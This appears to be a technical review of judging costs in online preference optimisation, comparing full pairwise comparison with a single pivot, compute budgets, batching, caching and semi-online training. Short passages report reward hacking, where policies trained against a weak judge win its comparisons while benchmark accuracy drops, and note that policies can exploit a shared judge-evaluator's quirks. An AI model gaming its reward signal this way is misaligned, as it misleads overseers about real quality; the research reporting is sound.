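# Faster reward judgments for preference optimisation: cost, shortcuts and loss of quality

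## How do judgments of rollouts become training pairs?

Preference optimisation trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the better answer more probable and the worse one less probable. In the online version, the model being trained, called the policy, generates new answers at each step. It produces several complete answers to a prompt, called rollouts, and a second language model, the judge, scores or compares them. The training program then adjusts the policy's weights according to these judgments, and the slightly changed policy generates the next batch.

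The judge may be many times larger than the policy, and it often writes out some reasoning before each verdict, so judging can become the slowest part of training. Yet a cheaper verdict changes what the policy learns. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, work from Meta's research laboratory FAIR, tried comparing every rollout with one common rival, the pivot, instead of with all the others. Their trained models came out worse, and they left faster judging at the same quality as an open question. (Some reinforcement-learning papers use "pivot" for a turning point inside a generated text. Here the word only ever means the common rival used in judging.)

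### One training step

Tan and colleagues applied the method unusually early, during pretraining, so their prompts were passages of ordinary text rather than questions from users. The policy, a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters, generated 16 continuations of each passage, with enough randomness that they differed. Each continuation was 128 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). In the runs that aimed at general quality, the judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

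For quality, the judge received the passage and two continuations, and had to pick the more coherent continuation or, if both were coherent, the one that was more factual and otherwise better. Choosing the better of two rollouts is called pairwise judgment. For safety, the same team used pointwise judgment, in which the judge scores one rollout without seeing the others. The judge received a single text and had to answer whether it was safe. Factuality was also judged pointwise, but with the human-written continuation as a reference. A continuation scored 1 for no hallucination, 0.5 for a possible one and 0 for a definite one. A third type is listwise judgment, in which the judge receives three or more rollouts in one query and ranks them or chooses among them.

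A pointwise score can serve as a reward as it stands. A pairwise verdict can't, because it only records who won one contest. Tan and colleagues therefore ran a full comparison, meaning that the judge compared every pair in the group. The winner of each contest got 1 and the loser 0, and the average over a rollout's contests became its reward. In other words the reward is the share of comparisons won. With four invented rollouts it looks like this:

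| Rollout | against A | against B | against C | against D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| C | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 0.33 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.00 |

Online DPO, the training method in most of these runs, takes the rollout with the highest reward as the "chosen" answer and the one with the lowest as the "rejected" answer. Here A is chosen and D is rejected. The update does not use B and C, which served only as opponents. When training for factuality, the team added the two kinds of reward, so a continuation that won 80 per cent of its contests but contained a possible hallucination would score 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3.

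These rewards are purely relative. Each comparison has exactly one winner, so the average reward in any group is one half, whether the rollouts are all excellent or all gibberish, and a bad rollout can score 1.00 if the others are worse. This is a concern early in pretraining. In some runs, Tan and colleagues added the passage's original continuation, or a stronger model's rewrite of it, to the candidates. The judge favoured these at first, but increasingly picked the policy's own rollouts as training went on.

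### Why a language model does the judging

Some tasks need no judge, such as mathematics problems where a program can compare the final answer with a known one. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a checker that treats 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number. No such program exists for the coherence of a paragraph, and a request for advice has no single right answer. Programs often can't check safety and factuality in free text either.

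People could label the rollouts instead, but they cannot keep pace with a loop that produces new ones at every step. A scalar reward model can, because it outputs one number per answer in a single pass, without written reasoning. Lanchantin and colleagues used one with 8 billion parameters for their open-ended prompts. A general language model acting as judge is slower, but its prompt sets the criterion, so Tan and colleagues could switch GPT-OSS-120B from judging quality to judging factuality by changing the prompt. They also cite several studies in which judges became more reliable when they wrote an analysis before the verdict, though generating that extra text is a large part of why they are slow.

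### The DPO loss

DPO stands for direct preference optimisation. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it for a fixed set of human preferences; the online variant keeps the formula and builds the pairs during training. For one pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

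Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the policy with its current weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the same answer under a reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model.

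The formula derives from an older method, which first trains a reward model and then maximises its reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the policy has drifted from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the known solution of that problem to express the reward in terms of the optimal policy. An answer's reward equals $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between its probability under that policy and under the reference, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They then assumed the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, in which the chance that one answer beats another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. The prompt term cancels in that difference, which leaves the expression above and no separate reward model to train.

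If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, both ratios are 1, their logs are 0, and the loss is 0.693. With $\beta$ at 0.1, doubling the probability of the chosen answer and halving that of the rejected one raises the bracket to 0.139 and lowers the loss to 0.626. Each update raises the log-probability of $y_c$ and lowers that of $y_r$, with a stronger effect where the policy still ranks the pair the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

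The DPO loss does not include the judge's reward. Once A and D form the pair, it makes no difference whether they scored 1.00 and 0.00 or 0.55 and 0.45. The six verdicts, or the 120 in a full comparison of 16 rollouts, affect the policy only by determining which two texts are chosen. Missing the best rollout therefore matters, because, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out, the DPO objective has no explicit signal that raises the probability of good answers absent from the training pairs.

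### Why the best and the worst

The formula can use any pair of rollouts whose order is known. Lanchantin and colleagues only briefly explain why they pair the best with the worst, citing the method's "simplicity and stability".

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) provide better support in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. They sampled 200 answers per prompt, scored them with a scalar reward model, and picked answers at seven points in the score distribution: the minimum, the maximum, the mean ($\mu$), and one and two standard deviations ($\sigma$) either side of the mean. They then trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings, for each of four starting models. Training on pairs with similar scores helped little. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a win rate of 34.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, when the chosen answer was at $\mu+2\sigma$ and the rejected one at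 $\mu+\sigma$. It reached 48.2 per cent when the rejected answer was at $\mu-2\sigma$ instead.

That result favours wide gaps, but not the widest possible. Pairing samples two standard deviations above and below the mean beat the conventional pairing of highest with lowest by about 3 points, and as the number of samples grew from 5 to 200, the conventional pairing stopped helping or did harm. It also gave the lowest training loss but a weaker model, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as a sign of overfitting. The problem seems to affect mainly very large groups, so it may matter less for online DPO with 16 rollouts. If scores are roughly normal, the lowest of 16 lies on average about 1.8 standard deviations below the mean, close to the recommended two, while the lowest of 200 lies about 2.7 below.

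Other papers form pairs differently. *OffSeeker* (2026), on research agents, pairs each of the top two answers with each of the bottom two and keeps the pairs whose scores strictly differ. In *ReNCE*, Zhang and Stratos (2026) trained on mathematics problems with groups of eight rollouts. Averaging the DPO loss over every pairing of a top-scoring rollout with a lower-scoring one did about as well as using one sampled pair. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) skipped the ranking, drew pairs at random, asked for a verdict on each, and trained on the verdicts. An elaborate method for picking informative pairs gave no consistent improvement over random drawing and took about 20 times as long per cycle. The study did not test random pairs against pairs of the best and worst from a full comparison, so it does not show that ranking is unnecessary.

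### GRPO uses the whole group

The main alternative to online DPO is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. GRPO also samples a group of rollouts and gives each a reward. It then calculates each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The update raises or lowers the probability of every token in the rollout in proportion to this advantage, within limits that stop the policy from moving too far at once. For the four rollouts in the table, the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Unlike in online DPO, B and C affect the update, and so do the distances between rewards.

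If all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. DPO has the same problem, since it needs a better and a worse answer to form a pair.

GRPO and DPO are more similar than they look. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) rewrote the advantage as a rollout's average reward difference from all members of its group, divided by the spread of the group's rewards. Ignoring limits on step size, a GRPO update is therefore a sum over all pairs in the group, each weighted by its reward gap. For rewards that are either right or wrong, *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) and *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) both derive this pairwise form, and the second also proves that the DPO gradient uses the same pairwise differences with different positive weights. In a group of two, the advantage depends only on the order of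 the rewards.

It is unsettled whether online DPO or GRPO trains better. Lanchantin and colleagues used each to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On open-ended prompts, online DPO led on AlpacaEval, 83.1 to 75.2 under one evaluating model, and GRPO led on Arena-Hard, 54.3 to 50.4 under another. Zhang and Stratos call the evidence for online DPO inconclusive. In their runs, GRPO averaged 60.3 over six mathematics benchmarks, against 57.8 for a DPO variant that refreshes its rollouts every few updates. GRPO's lead comes entirely from two small sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and 2025, and the DPO variant was ahead on the other four benchmarks. The open-ended comparison is more relevant to text that needs a judge, and neither method clearly won it.

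Tan and colleagues had a practical reason to prefer DPO, which can learn from text from any source, including the original continuations and the rewrites. GRPO is built for samples from the current policy or one very close to it.

### What a cheaper verdict can change

When DPO uses only the two extremes, some judging errors don't change the training pair. If the judge had ranked C above B, the pair would still be A over D, though under GRPO the advantages of B and C would swap. But if the judge had preferred D to A, A and B would tie for first with two wins each, and C and D would tie for last with one each. DPO might then train the policy on B over C, a pair with a much smaller real difference in quality.

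Those stray mistakes may partly cancel over many prompts, but a consistent bias in the judge does not, because training rewards whatever exploits it. The policy can then raise its reward without improving, which researchers call reward hacking. When Oh and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small scoring model that needs little compute, as the judge, policies often won more than 90 per cent of DeBERTa-judged comparisons against their own starting point, while their average accuracy on standard benchmarks could fall by more than 10 per cent. They deliberately chose a weak judge to provoke this failure, and the trade-off was milder with the stronger reward models in the same experiments.

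## Where does the time go, and how much of the wait can be hidden?

The cost of judging depends on the number of judge calls, the text that the judge reads and writes in each, and the size of the judge, or more exactly the part of it that works on each token. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for every token, where a parameter counts as active if the model uses it on that token. The judging work for one prompt is then about

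$$C \approx 2\,N_{\text{active}} \times n_{\text{calls}} \times n_{\text{repeats}} \times (t_{\text{read}} + t_{\text{written}})$$

Here $N_{\text{active}}$ is the number of active parameters, $n_{\text{repeats}}$ is the number of times the judge answers the same question, and the two $t$ terms are the tokens per call. The formula ignores the extra computation for attention over long texts. It measures total computation, which determines the cost of GPU time, but not how long training has to wait, because many calls can run at once.

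### Calls per run

In their quality runs, Tan and colleagues used a batch size of 256, 16 rollouts per passage and 2,000 training steps. Assuming that each item in the batch is one passage that yields one training pair, the counts are:

| Scheme | Calls per passage | Calls per step | Calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot | 16 | 4,096 | 8.2 million |
| Full comparison | 120 | 30,720 | 61.4 million |
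| Full comparison, both orders | 240 | 61,440 | 122.9 million |
| Full comparison, five repeats | 600 | 153,600 | 307.2 million |
| Full comparison, both orders, five repeats | 1,200 | 307,200 | 614.4 million |

The pivot removes 87 per cent of the calls, though it made the trained models worse. (A pivot from within the group needs 15 calls, since it isn't compared with itself.) The reduction is greater for larger groups. With 32 rollouts, a full comparison takes 496 calls per passage and a pivot takes 32. This matters because Tan and colleagues generally got better models from more rollouts, but stopped at 16 because of the computing required.

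The lower rows of the table are included because single verdicts are unreliable. A judge may favour whichever answer comes first in its prompt. Asking again with the answers swapped exposes this but doubles the number of calls. Repeating the same question averages out the randomness in the judge's sampling. In their safety runs, Tan and colleagues used a smaller judge, fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and asked it for each safety and quality judgment five times. They also added the original continuation to the 16 rollouts, making 17 candidates and 136 pairs. If the five repeats covered every pair, each passage needed 680 comparisons and 85 safety checks, which comes to about 392 million calls over 2,000 steps.

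### Tokens per call

If the judge writes 300 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, it would write 36,000 tokens per passage in a full comparison, while the policy writes only 2,048 (16 rollouts of 128 tokens). Even with a pivot, the judge would write 4,800 tokens, more than twice as many as the policy.

The figure of 300 tokens is an assumption, but a plausible one. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025), a comparison of open models, reports that the GPT-OSS models averaged about 200 output tokens across its tests. Tan and colleagues capped their fine-tuned judge's output at 512 tokens during training. Outputs of 200 and 512 tokens would give totals of 24,000 and 61,000 tokens per passage.

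The judge also has to read. Passage and continuation together could fill 2,048 tokens in these runs, so a passage could be up to 1,920 tokens long. With a passage of that length, two continuations and the instructions, one call comes to about 2,300 tokens and 120 calls to about 276,000, nearly eight times as much as the judge writes. Reading would dominate by the formula, but it takes much less time per token than writing, because a model can process all the tokens of a prompt together but must finish each new token before it can start the next. Most of the reading also repeats the same passage, and a cache can avoid that repetition.

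### Active parameters

GPT-OSS-120B, the judge in the quality runs, needs less arithmetic than its name suggests. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it has 116.8 billion parameters but activates only 5.1 billion per token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each expert layer contains 128 blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router sends each token through four of them. Llama-3.1-8B is a dense model, which uses all of its roughly 8 billion parameters on every token, so it needs about 1.6 times as much arithmetic per token as GPT-OSS-120B. If the calls were equally long, Llama's 680 comparisons per passage in the safety runs would have needed about nine times as much arithmetic as a full set of 120 comparisons by GPT-OSS-120B.

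The larger model needs more memory. Any token may use any expert, so all the experts have to be loaded. The weights of GPT-OSS-120B take up 60.8 GiB even when compressed to about four bits per parameter. They fit on a single 80 GB GPU, but leave less than 20 GiB for everything else. Llama-3.1-8B takes about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter.

However, the number of active parameters is a poor guide to speed. *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025) compared that model's performance in deployment with that of dense models of 32 and 34 billion parameters. GPT-OSS-20B activates 3.6 billion parameters, about a ninth as many. Yet calculating speeds from the study's per-parameter figures gives about 31 tokens per second for GPT-OSS-20B, only 20 to 30 per cent more than the 24 to 26 for the dense models. The study tested a single short setting (a context of 2,048 tokens and 64 generated tokens), and a busy judge server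 may behave differently.

A comparison from actual training shows a larger gain. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model on medical questions, using a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Replacing a dense 32-billion-parameter judge with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which has about a tenth as many active parameters (3 billion), cut judging time from 60 to 18 seconds per step, a 3.3-fold speedup. However, the trained policy's score on HealthBench-500, a medical test, fell from 56.4 to 48.9, which the paper describes as only a slight degradation. A mixture-of-experts judge need not lower the score, since training with another one, GPT-OSS-120B, produced a policy that scored 56.6.

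According to the formula, most of the computation in the quality runs almost certainly went into the judge's writing. Each token that the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, writes takes about 3.6 times as much arithmetic as a token from the 1.4-billion-parameter policy. At 300 tokens per verdict, the judge's writing alone would need about 64 times the arithmetic of the policy's. The DPO update takes more arithmetic than the sampling because it runs forwards and backwards through two full texts, but it needs only about an eighth as much as the judge's writing.

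That probably understates the update's share of the time. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), a study of finer-grained rewards, points out that an inference engine takes less time to generate a token than a training step takes to process one. The study therefore timed each stage and compared methods at equal training time. GRPO spent most of its time on updates when the reward was only a check of the final outcome.

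### Total work and waiting time

The 30,720 comparisons in a step, 120 for each passage, do not depend on each other. With enough GPUs they could all run at once, and the wait would be only as long as the slowest comparison. With few GPUs the comparisons queue, and the wait is roughly the total work divided by the hardware's throughput. The wait can never be shorter than either of these two times.

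*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between total work and the longest chain of operations that must happen in order. When a model generates text, this chain grows in proportion to the length of the output, so a judge that writes 300 tokens has to make about 300 passes in sequence, however many GPUs are available. A scalar reward model needs only one pass.

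This makes the number of calls a misleading measure of speed for some schemes. In a knockout tournament, 16 rollouts need only 15 comparisons, an eighth as many as a full comparison. But each round needs the winners of the previous one, so the 15 comparisons have to run in four successive rounds. If a verdict takes three seconds and GPUs are unlimited, the full comparison would take three seconds and the knockout twelve. The knockout's rounds also shrink, from 2,048 calls across the batch to 1,024, 512 and 256, so GPUs that were busy in the first round may be mostly idle in the last. On a small cluster the knockout would still be much faster, because waiting for a free GPU adds more time there than waiting for earlier rounds to finish.

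*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two judges in matched training runs. One was an 8-billion-parameter model that generated its judgments, and the other was a probe, a small scoring component attached to a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The generative judge used 84,662 seconds of judging time and the probe used 8,046, a ratio of 10.5, although the generative judge's model was only 4.7 times as large. These figures add up the duration of all calls, and since calls can overlap, the difference in elapsed training time may be much smaller.

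### The judge's share of a training step

In most measurements of reinforcement learning for language models, generating the rollouts takes most of the time and judging them takes little. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that rollouts took 91 per cent of the time for a mathematics model and 84 per cent for a coding model, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. A survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), collects estimates from roughly 70 to over 90 per cent. Both papers concern reasoning tasks, where answers are long and a program can often check them.

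Two studies timed the judge separately:

| Study | Longest rollout | Judge | Generating rollouts | Judging | Updating the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 16,000 tokens | 7B | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 4,096 tokens | dense 32B | 35% | 52% | 13% |

The first row comes from *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a system for faster training. The policy had 14 billion parameters, twice as many as the judge, and the judge scored each answer on its own. With eight rollouts per prompt, comparing every pair would have needed 28 calls instead of 8. If each call took the same time, the extra calls alone would have raised the judge's share of the time to about a fifth.

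In the second row, the policy had 7 billion parameters and the judge 32 billion. At each step, Zhou and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 64 prompts and called the judge separately for every criterion. Answers had 11.5 criteria on average, which made 5,888 calls. Judging took 60 seconds, generation 40 and the update 15, even though the judge ran on its own server with eight H200 GPUs.

Video generation shows the same shift. Its reward models have begun to reason in text about many frames of each clip, and *StageBreaker* (2026) found that judging and policy updates together took 63 to 75 per cent of a step. The study doesn't separate the two, and policy updates are unusually slow for video, so judging alone could take much less.

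The FAIR quality runs resemble the second row of the table more than the first, but are more extreme. The rollouts were 128 tokens long, the judge had more active parameters than the policy had in total, and each step needed five times as many judge calls as Zhou and colleagues made. Their lighter judge handled about 330 calls per second on its server. At that rate, GPT-OSS-120B would take about 94 seconds per step for a full comparison, or 52 hours over the run. A pivot would take about 12.5 seconds per step, or 7 hours in total, which suggests why it was tempting. The real times could easily differ severalfold, since the calls differ in length and more judge GPUs would shorten the wait.

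### Batching and caching

Batching can remove some of this time without changing the judge's decisions. Generating text uses a GPU inefficiently, because for each new token the GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory and does comparatively little arithmetic with them. Batching processes many calls together, so the GPU can use the same fetched weights for all of them. Unlike listwise judgment, it doesn't add text to the judge's prompt.

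Judges often get too few calls at once to keep a GPU busy. Gao and colleagues note that training systems commonly reserve a fixed share of the GPUs, for example a quarter, for the judge. In their measurements, a GPU reserved for a 7-billion-parameter judge averaged about 23 per cent utilisation because finished answers arrived in small groups. A full comparison supplies thousands of independent calls at a time, so the limit is instead the memory in which the engine stores intermediate results for each call. GPT-OSS-120B is at a disadvantage here because its weights fill most of an 80 GB GPU and leave little room for those results.

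Those intermediate results can also be cached. When several prompts begin with exactly the same text, the engine can process that text once and reuse the result. Tan and colleagues' quality prompt suits this well because it starts with one introductory sentence and the passage, followed by the two continuations and then the remaining instructions. All 120 calls for a passage therefore share an opening of up to about 1,940 tokens. Processing that opening only once would cut the total from 276,000 tokens to about 43,000.

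The engine can save a little more by reusing cached results when several calls have the same first continuation. In a full comparison, the first continuation could always be one of 15 rollouts, and caching each of them would reduce the total to about 30,000. The second continuation can't be reused in this way, because a cached result is valid only if everything before it is identical. Caching also doesn't reduce the 36,000 tokens that the judge writes, which then account for about half of the remaining computation and most of the sequential waiting.

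### Judging while the policy is still writing

In the simplest training loop, all rollouts must finish before judging starts, and all judging must finish before the update. However, the judge can start on each answer as soon as it is complete, while others are still being generated. This changes neither the verdicts nor the policy weights used to generate the rollouts.

For training runs that mixed mathematics, coding and question answering, Gao and colleagues measured speedups of 1.48, 1.35 and 1.18 times from this change. Only question answering used a language model as judge, so the figures also include time saved on running test programs. The smallest speedup was for the largest model, whose answers could run to 32,000 tokens, because generation took up so much of the step that little else was left to hide. They also placed the judge on the same GPUs as the policy instead of reserving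 some for it. Dividing each GPU between the two models reduced interference and made steps up to 1.25 times faster.

If generation and judging run fully in parallel, together they still take as long as the slower of the two. Zhou and colleagues calculated, but did not measure, that overlap would shorten their step from 115 to 75 seconds, because the 40 seconds of generation would run during the 60 seconds of judging. With the lighter judge, the 18 seconds of judging would run during generation, and the step would take 55 seconds. Both figures are optimistic because judging cannot start until the first answers are complete. In the FAIR setting, judging probably takes much longer than generation, so overlap would hide the generation time but leave a wait for nearly all the judging.

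Pairwise judging is also harder to overlap with generation than pointwise scoring, because a comparison can't start until both rollouts exist. When eight of 16 rollouts are complete, only 28 of the 120 comparisons are possible, and 15 have to wait for the last rollout. If the pivot is one of the rollouts, no comparison can begin until that rollout is done. A pivot from outside the group, such as the passage's original continuation, avoids this delay. The delays hardly matter when all rollouts stop at 128 tokens, because they finish at nearly the same time. It is then more useful to overlap work on different passages, with the judge comparing the rollouts for one while the policy writes those for another.

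How to divide the GPUs then becomes a separate problem. According to *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (2026), generation, judging and updates all need substantial GPU resources when training with reasoning judges. Under a fixed division, any stage that finishes early leaves its GPUs idle.

### Training on slightly old rollouts

A more radical option is to train the policy on one set of judged rollouts while the judge works on the next. Updates then don't have to wait for each verdict, but the policy has changed by the time a verdict arrives. A verdict that A is better than B still holds, though the policy may no longer write A or B.

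Lanchantin and colleagues measured how much this matters for DPO. They used one copy of the policy to generate answers and another for training, and copied the trained weights to the generator every $s$ steps. Training is fully online when $s = 1$ and offline when the generator is never updated. They called everything in between semi-online.

| Generator refreshed | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
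|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| Every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable |
| Never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| (Before training) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |

On mathematics, refreshing every 100 steps did as well as refreshing at every step, within the margin of error. Results on open-ended prompts were less consistent. Lanchantin and colleagues describe semi-online and online training as performing similarly, and the differences are small compared with the 30 points that offline training lost on AlpacaEval. But refreshing every 10 steps lost 7.4 points on Arena-Hard, well outside the reported uncertainty. Refreshing every 5 steps lost almost nothing on Arena-Hard but 4.4 points on AlpacaEval. With one run per setting, it is hard to tell whether old data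 or chance caused these losses.

The failure at 100 steps may partly reflect the size of the dataset. The open-ended runs used 1,000 prompts in batches of 32, so the policy would have gone through them all three times in 100 steps, before the generator caught up. The two tasks also had different optimiser settings, and the team regularly updated the DPO reference model in the mathematics runs. Tan and colleagues' quality runs were closer to the mathematics runs in one respect, since their 2,000 steps of 256 passages used only about half of the 983,520 available. It is unknown whether the same delay would lower judged quality.

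These experiments also don't show how much time a delay saves. They used a fast scalar reward model for the open-ended prompts, and Lanchantin and colleagues note that any speedup depends on the implementation. In the FAIR setting, a refresh every 10 steps would let the judge process 307,200 comparisons as one pool, which would keep its GPUs evenly busy and prevent a few slow verdicts from holding up an update. But the judge would still have to complete an average of 30,720 comparisons in the time of one training step. If it can't, the updates will run out of judged pairs and have to wait, unless the judge is given more GPUs or less work.

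Gao and colleagues object that training on old rollouts often reduces accuracy, and give this as a reason to keep generation and updates in step. Their experiments compare only systems that do this, so they don't measure the loss of accuracy. Their objection is also aimed mainly at methods such as GRPO. Lanchantin and colleagues kept GRPO fully online because the theory for using it on older samples was unclear.

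Old rollouts can also enter training by accident. Generation usually runs in a separate inference engine, which needs a fresh copy of the weights after each update. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that if the transfer fails, the engine keeps generating from an outdated policy with no error message. A team that meant to refresh every 5 steps could then be training on rollouts from much older weights, and would notice only if it logged which weights produced each rollout.

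## What happened when every rollout was compared with one pivot?

Using one pivot removes most of the comparisons, whereas batching, caching and overlap keep them all and only shorten the wait. In the FAIR experiments, the policy trained with the pivot was worse, though how much worse depends heavily on the measure.

Tan and colleagues, whose paper was first titled *Self-Improving Pretraining*, describe the pivot as one selected generation, but in their results tables it is the passage's original continuation, which a person had usually written. The judge compared each rollout with this text once, so a rollout's quality reward was 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. A group of eight rollouts therefore needs 8 judge calls instead of 28. The policy, judge and training method were the same as in the full comparisons.

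### Quality and factuality training

To measure quality after training, the team had the policy continue 1,000 unseen passages, always choosing the most probable next token. GPT-OSS-120B then compared each continuation with one from the starting model. The win rate is the percentage of these comparisons that the trained policy won, so the starting model scores 50 by definition. The "coherence" score is misleadingly named. It comes from similar comparisons in which the judge had to pick the continuation with less repetition and ignore everything else. The standard tests are eight benchmarks of reading, common sense and general knowledge, which need no judge because they have fixed answers.

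All the trained policies in this table learned from eight rollouts per passage:

| Training goal | Measure | Before training | Pivot | Full comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Win rate | 50.0 | 72.1 | 84.3 |
| Quality | Coherence | 50.0 | 67.7 | 86.8 |
| Quality | Standard tests | 47.6 | 49.6 | 51.1 |
| Factuality | Win rate | 50.0 | 64.2 | 83.1 |
| Factuality | Factuality tests | 42.3 | 55.7 | 56.9 |
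| Factuality | Standard tests | 47.6 | 49.6 | 50.3 |

Every score still rose when training used the pivot. In quality training, the win rate rose about two thirds as much as it did with the full comparison, and coherence rose about half as much. In factuality training, the win rate rose less than half as much.

In quality training, the full comparison gained only 3.5 points on the standard tests, so the pivot's 1.5-point shortfall is a substantial share of the gain. The pivot policy scored lower on seven of the eight benchmarks in both quality and factuality training, and led by only 0.2 points on the remaining one each time. Some of its losses were just as small, so this is modest evidence of a consistent loss, but it doesn't depend on any judge's preferences.

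The factuality scores need a separate explanation. Factuality had its own pointwise score, so the pivot changed only the quality half of the reward. Counting both kinds of judgment, it cut the calls per passage from 36 to 16, which is a smaller saving than in quality training. The win rate fell by 18.9 points and the factuality score by only 1.2, roughly as one would expect if the pivot had spoiled the quality verdicts and left the factuality verdicts alone. (When all eight rollouts lose to the human text, factuality alone decides which pair the policy trains on.)

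Even the loss of 1.2 points is doubtful. The factuality score combines seven results, and the pivot policy was ahead on four of them. Nearly all of its deficit comes from the summarisation part of HaluEval, a test for invented facts, where it scored 77.9 against 87.6. On the other six results, its simple average is 51.5, against 51.2 for the full comparison. The summarisation score also seems erratic, since a policy trained with 16 rollouts and a full comparison scored 84.7, less than the one trained with eight. The pivot clearly reduced the judged quality of the text, but there is little sign that it made the policy less factual.

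Judged quality, measured here by win rate, is not the same as general ability. Tan and colleagues put a larger untuned model, Llama-3.1-8B, through the same evaluation. It scored 63.1 on the standard tests, far above any of the small policies, but its win rate was only 66.1, compared with 72.1 for the 1.4-billion-parameter policy trained with the pivot. Repetition may account for a good part of the win rate, because small untuned models tend to get stuck in loops when they always choose the most probable token, and a judge will mark that down. In quality training, the pivot's largest loss was on the repetition measure. Perhaps the policy trained with the pivot mainly failed to learn to stop repeating itself, though that is a guess without the texts.

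### Safety training

The safety runs used 16 rollouts and the smaller fine-tuned judge, with passages the team had selected for unsafe content. GPT-OSS-120B still did the evaluation.

| Training | Win rate, ordinary passages | Win rate, unsafe passages | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 76.9 |
| Next-token prediction on the same data | 54.5 | 52.6 | 75.5 |
| 16 rollouts, pivot | 59.6 | 51.9 | 89.0 |
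| 16 rollouts, full comparison | 71.1 | 72.0 | 88.9 |
| 16 rollouts and the original continuation, full comparison | 73.6 | 77.7 | 91.1 |

The last two rows differ in whether the policy could also learn from the original continuation. Tan and colleagues don't specify whether it could in the pivot run, so it isn't clear which row is the fair comparison. Compared with the last row, the pivot lowered the win rate by 14.0 points on ordinary passages and 25.8 on unsafe ones, and lowered safety by 2.1 points. Compared with the row above it, the win rate fell by 11.5 and 20.1 points, and there was no loss in safety. The judge scored safety pointwise, as it did factuality, and the pivot barely lowered either.

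After 2,000 steps of generating and judging 16 rollouts per passage, the policy wrote no better on unsafe passages than one that had continued ordinary pretraining on the same data. But this measure varies so much that the size of the loss means little. Another series used full comparison, with the original continuation, a safe rewrite of it and a varying number of rollouts as candidates. The win rate on unsafe passages was 52.3 with one rollout, 89.4 with two and 68.6 with four. Going from one rollout to two moved the score by 37 points, more than the whole loss attributed to the pivot, and no one has offered an explanation.

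Results were steadier on ordinary passages. When the candidates included the original continuation, the win rate rose from 55.7% with 1 rollout to 57.3% with 2, 63.0% with 4, 69.0% with 8 and 73.6% with 16. A loss of 11 to 14 points is larger than the gain from any one of these doublings.

The safety scores themselves are less orderly. In the same series they were 82.5, 86.2, 85.2, 85.4 and 91.1, so going from two rollouts to eight did not raise the score, while the next doubling added almost six points. A later part of the paper gives 92.3 for eight rollouts and 92.7 for 16, with an unexplained asterisk. Whether these come from new runs or a new evaluation of the old ones, the two scores for eight rollouts (85.4 and 92.3) appear to be for the same method, yet they differ by more than the pivot and the full comparison do.

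### One model as judge and evaluator

In the quality and factuality runs, GPT-OSS-120B was both the training judge and the final evaluator, and the win rate used the same prompt as the training verdicts. A policy that learned to match GPT-OSS-120B's particular preferences would therefore score well even if no one else preferred its text. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found an extreme form of this problem, in which policies scored ever higher with the small judge used to train them while a stronger judge marked them down.

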